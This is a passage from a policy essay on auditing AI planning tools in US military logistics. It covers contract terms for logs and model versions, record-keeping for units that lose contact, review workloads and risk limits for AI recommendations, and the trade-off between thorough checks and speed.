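In 2026 the Pentagon raised a similar worry in court about Anthropic, whose AI model Claude the military had been using. Anthropic's policies ban the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to an AFP report in The News, the government argued that the company might disable the model or change its behaviour during a war if it thought the military was crossing those limits. In a filing described in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company replied that it can neither see nor shut down its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, and that the Pentagon can test them before deployment. If Anthropic is right, a deployed copy is easier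 to audit because the supplier can't alter it remotely, but the supplier also has no logs to hand over, so the military must keep its own.

Fortune (2026) reports that the Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude because stopping at once could disrupt critical operations. After such a phase-out, nobody can rerun the model to reproduce its old recommendations unless someone has kept a working copy.

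Contracts can prevent many of these problems. The most detailed recent terms come from the General Services Administration (GSA), whose purchasing contracts serve agencies across the US government. GSA circulated a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March 2026 and published a revision for comment in June. Two law firms summarize the revision, one in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) and the other, PilieroMazza, in a client alert.

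| What an auditor needs | Draft term | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Supplier provides tools for recording all processing of government data | June version covers only tools that are commercially available and technically feasible |
| Notice of a new version | 30 days before a planned change; seven days after finding that a change has made answers worse | Leaves room for a week of bad recommendations |
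| Time to compare versions | Access to the new model alongside the old one, for 30 days (major versions) or 15 days (minor ones) | Supplier need only make reasonable efforts |
| Export of records | Open, machine-readable formats | Supplier normally deletes its own copy when the contract ends, so the agency must export first |
| Evidence for investigators | March version: supplier keeps relevant logs for at least 90 days after a security incident | Losing a convoy is not a security incident |

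The June version also requires that suppliers' audit logs not contain government data, which is another form of separated storage. The supplier's log might show that a certain model version answered a request at 14:05, while the agency's record holds the request and the answer. An investigator needs both records, so they should carry the same request number.

Suppliers would not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. An auditor can often recheck a plan without them. The clause gives the government the right to run its own automated tests on the live system without showing them to the supplier, which is more useful than access to that material. A planning office could run 50 saved cases through the model every morning and compare the answers with the previous day's. A sudden shift would suggest that the model had changed, even if no one had sent a notice.

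The clause might not cover logistics tools at all. It applies only to large language models, and it exempts contracts where the language model is "incidental" to the main purpose. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) points out that the draft does not define "incidental". A supplier whose optimiser makes the plan and whose language model only describes it could claim the exemption. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, objects that the duties are unworkable for developers of open-weight models. The objection is fair, because a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download may have no contract with the companies that use it.

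Defence purchasing has one stronger term. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Requiring approval is better than requiring only notice, but a contracting office could approve a new model without telling the duty officer. The published text sets no terms for logs, export or investigators' access. Kane and Chaudhry add that the memorandum names no office to carry out the assurance it calls for and allocates no funding for the work.

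Other measures are weaker. The U.S. defence act for the 2026 financial year (U.S. Congress, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602*) orders model contract terms on data rights for the intelligence agencies, but only "for consideration". OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) directs agencies to pay attention to data portability so that they don't become dependent on one supplier. A U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *Protecting AI and Cloud in Defense Competition Act* (2025), proposed fines for suppliers that break its rules on government data. Congress Docket's summary, *To provide for certain requirements relating to cloud, data infrastructure*, lists auditability among the issues the bill addresses.

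An agency buying a planning tool now should therefore write the missing terms itself. The most important term would require the supplier to preserve the logs and the model version after any serious accident, and to give the accident's investigators access to both.

### Units that lose contact

In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises American forces to assume that most future operations will have poor connections or none, because enemies will jam signals and attack networks and satellites. The Joint Sustainment Decision Tool is meant for such conditions. These conditions make work harder for auditors as well as planners, because units that can't communicate soon hold different data.

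Suppose a regional office and a depot both list 400 units of blood at the depot when the connection fails. The office promises 300 units to the flooded hospital, and the depot, unaware of this, loads 200 for a field clinic. Each recommendation was sound given the data its user had, but together they require 500 units. When the connection returns, a database that keeps only the latest entry will erase one of the decisions and the evidence of the conflict.

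Each unit should therefore keep its own record and only add to it. Merging two records then means putting their entries side by side and flagging any conflicts for a person to resolve. Each entry should also include the model version, since a depot offline for three weeks may still be using an old road model.

The order of events can be harder to establish. Suppose the depot's clock runs 12 minutes fast. Its record shows that an officer sent a truck towards the bridge at 14:10, and the roads office closed the bridge at 14:05, so the officer seems to have ignored the closure. In fact the truck left at 13:58. Whenever the units reconnect, software can compare their clocks and store the difference, but a clock may have drifted or somebody may have reset it since the last comparison.

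Message numbers are more reliable than clock times. Each decision record lists the number of the last message the unit had received from each other office. If the bridge closure notice was message 42 and the depot's record stops at 41, the depot did not have the notice when the officer decided.

None of this stops two units from promising the same blood. To prevent that, the office could agree in advance to let the depot commit up to 150 units of blood on its own and commit the other 250 itself. One may then run short while the other has blood to spare. The local record also raises the problem of secrecy again, because an enemy who captures the depot's laptop gets the depot's plans. The laptop should hold only what the unit needs, in encrypted form, with a copy on another vehicle in case the laptop is lost.

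Armed forces already practise for lost connections. EIN Presswire's *Fort to Port to the Front Lines*, an army release, describes exercises in which troops open a port at short notice and evaluators simulate communications blackouts. The teams must keep the cargo-tracking database accurate throughout. The evaluators could also test decision records in these exercises by asking an outsider to reconstruct one choice a team made during a blackout.

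### Tools built in a day

In February 2026, at the start of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, Transportation Command put data scientists beside the staff in its operations centre. Its chief data and AI officer, Ryan Samuelson, told Vincent that they built about 33 applications in the first two weeks. He wanted a usable first version within 24 hours, which the team would then improve based on users' comments. One application searched diplomatic cables for news that affected the command, such as limits on overflights. Another summarised the previous day's movements in about 15 seconds, a job that used to occupy four or five people for hours.

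The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* adds that other tools predicted demand for munitions and filled gaps in fuel and maintenance data. It also notes that Samuelson is the only source for the figures.

The tools in these examples mostly supply information for plans, but their errors can still reach a recommendation. If the cable summary omits a new ban on overflights, a planner may route an aircraft through closed airspace. If one tool estimates a missing fuel level and another treats the estimate as a measurement, nobody using the second tool's output can tell that it relies on an estimate.

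Nobody can fully validate a tool in 24 hours, but the team connected everything to the Maven platform, and a shared platform could log each tool's data, version and users without extra work for the builders. The builders could also attach a short label listing the tool's purpose, owner, data sources, known faults and expiry date. The expiry date may be the most useful item, because emergency tools tend to stay in use after the emergency ends. Samuelson said that about half of the 33 tools were still in use in the autumn. If every tool had been set to switch off after 30 days unless someone other than its builder had tested it, about 16 would have needed that test to stay in use.

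### Four hundred recommendations a day

A busy planning office might receive 400 recommendations a day. Reviewing them all at three minutes each would take 20 hours. In an eight-hour day, one reviewer could either check 160 and leave 240 unread, or check all 400 at 72 seconds each.

Reviewers under this kind of pressure can approve almost anything. Kane and Chaudhry cite an investigation by +972 Magazine into Lavender, an Israeli military system that flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers put its error rate at about 10 per cent, and reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person. The Israeli military disputes parts of the report. Choosing people to attack is very different from planning supplies, but the workload calculation is similar. Reviewing all 37,000 people would have taken 1,850 hours at three minutes each, compared with about 206 hours at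 20 seconds each.

The office can hire more reviewers, but it should also sort recommendations by how much a review could matter. Under a hypothetical scheme of this kind, one person has just enough time to do the day's reviews.

| Tier | Which recommendations | Number | Review | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | An error could kill, and nobody could correct it in time | 20 | Ten minutes each | 200 |
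| Short | An error could kill but is correctable, or a plausible change in an input would reverse the advice | 60 | Three minutes each | 180 |
| Sampled | All others | 320 | Automatic checks on all; a person spends three minutes on each of 32 chosen at random | 96 |

The total is 476 minutes, which leaves four minutes for lunch, so a real office would need some help.

The scheme depends on measuring closeness to a break-even value properly. The convoy's margin looks wide but is based on an old bridge inspection. Another route's estimated chance might be only 0.03 above its break-even value, but the route could still be a safe choice if good evidence makes that estimate accurate to within 0.01. The software should therefore compare the break-even value with the range of plausible values rather than with the best estimate alone.

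The error a reviewer ought to catch can also put a recommendation in the wrong tier. If the system wrongly lists insulin as needing no refrigeration, it may treat a delivery in an ordinary truck as routine. People should set the severity of each type of cargo in advance, and the random sample gives the office a small chance each day of discovering such mistakes. If one in 100 recommendations in the sampled tier is bad, the reviewer will find about one of the bad ones every three days, and the other nine in ten will go through. The sample measures how often recommendations in that tier are wrong, so the office can use it to decide when to tighten the rules.

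Small approvals can also add up. Suppose the blood bank holds 400 units and wants to keep 150 in reserve for emergencies. Thirty clinics each ask for ten units. Each request is routine and takes only 2.5 per cent of the original stock, but together they leave 100 units. No reviewer was explicitly asked to approve using part of the reserve. The software should keep a running total and send the 26th request, which would cut the stock to 140, for full review.

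The same applies to risk. If each of the 288 recommendations that nobody reads has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of causing a death, the chance of at least one death that day is 1 − 0.999²⁸⁸, or about 25 per cent. A junior officer authorised to accept small risks would have accepted a large one over the course of 288 approvals. Commanders who set a risk tolerance should therefore limit the total risk per day as well as the risk of each decision. Recommendations that share a road or a data source also need a joint limit, because one stale report could make them all fail at once.

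### Whether checking takes too long

The main objection to requiring checks is that people may die while somebody carries them out. In NSPM-11, the White House blames earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the military's use of AI, and orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers. Kane and Chaudhry report that certifying a system as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, while AI models may change every few weeks. During that time, planners keep using spreadsheets, which also contain errors and may not be audited either. A fair comparison is therefore between the new tool with fewer checks and the old method, including its faults.

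Kane and Chaudhry would speed up the security certification but keep a separate test of whether the system does what its supplier claims. They argue that skipping this test may even slow adoption, because people learn to avoid a tool whose failures nobody has studied. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements. They also cite the American Patriot air-defence batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran largely automatically, and a later inquiry found that the operators had no way to question their output. Convoy decisions usually allow some minutes, rather than the seconds available in air defence.

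An agency can also do most of the slow work before the crisis. Besides checking the model and the goal, it can clear its reviewers, sign its contracts, divide the stock between units that might lose contact, and build tools. EIN Presswire's *Air Force Forges Decision Advantage through Logistics C2 Hackathon* describes a week in which US Air Force analysts and programmers built prototypes for routing aircraft and ranking cargo. An agency could test such prototypes properly before anyone needed them.

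On the night, the officer would only need to check the bridge, the stock count and the weather, and could do much of that while crews load the vehicles. If loading takes 40 minutes and the call to the roads office takes ten, the call delays departure only if it changes the plan. Crews could reduce that delay by loading both the convoy and the aircraft, if there is enough blood and enough people.

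Preparation won't cover a crisis that nobody expected, and sometimes even ten minutes is too long to wait. For those cases the agency needs a bypass, with a named officer who may skip the review, an automatic record of the decision, and a full review the next day. The agency should also count how often officers use the bypass. If a third of all recommendations go through it, the normal review is too slow or the office has too few reviewers.
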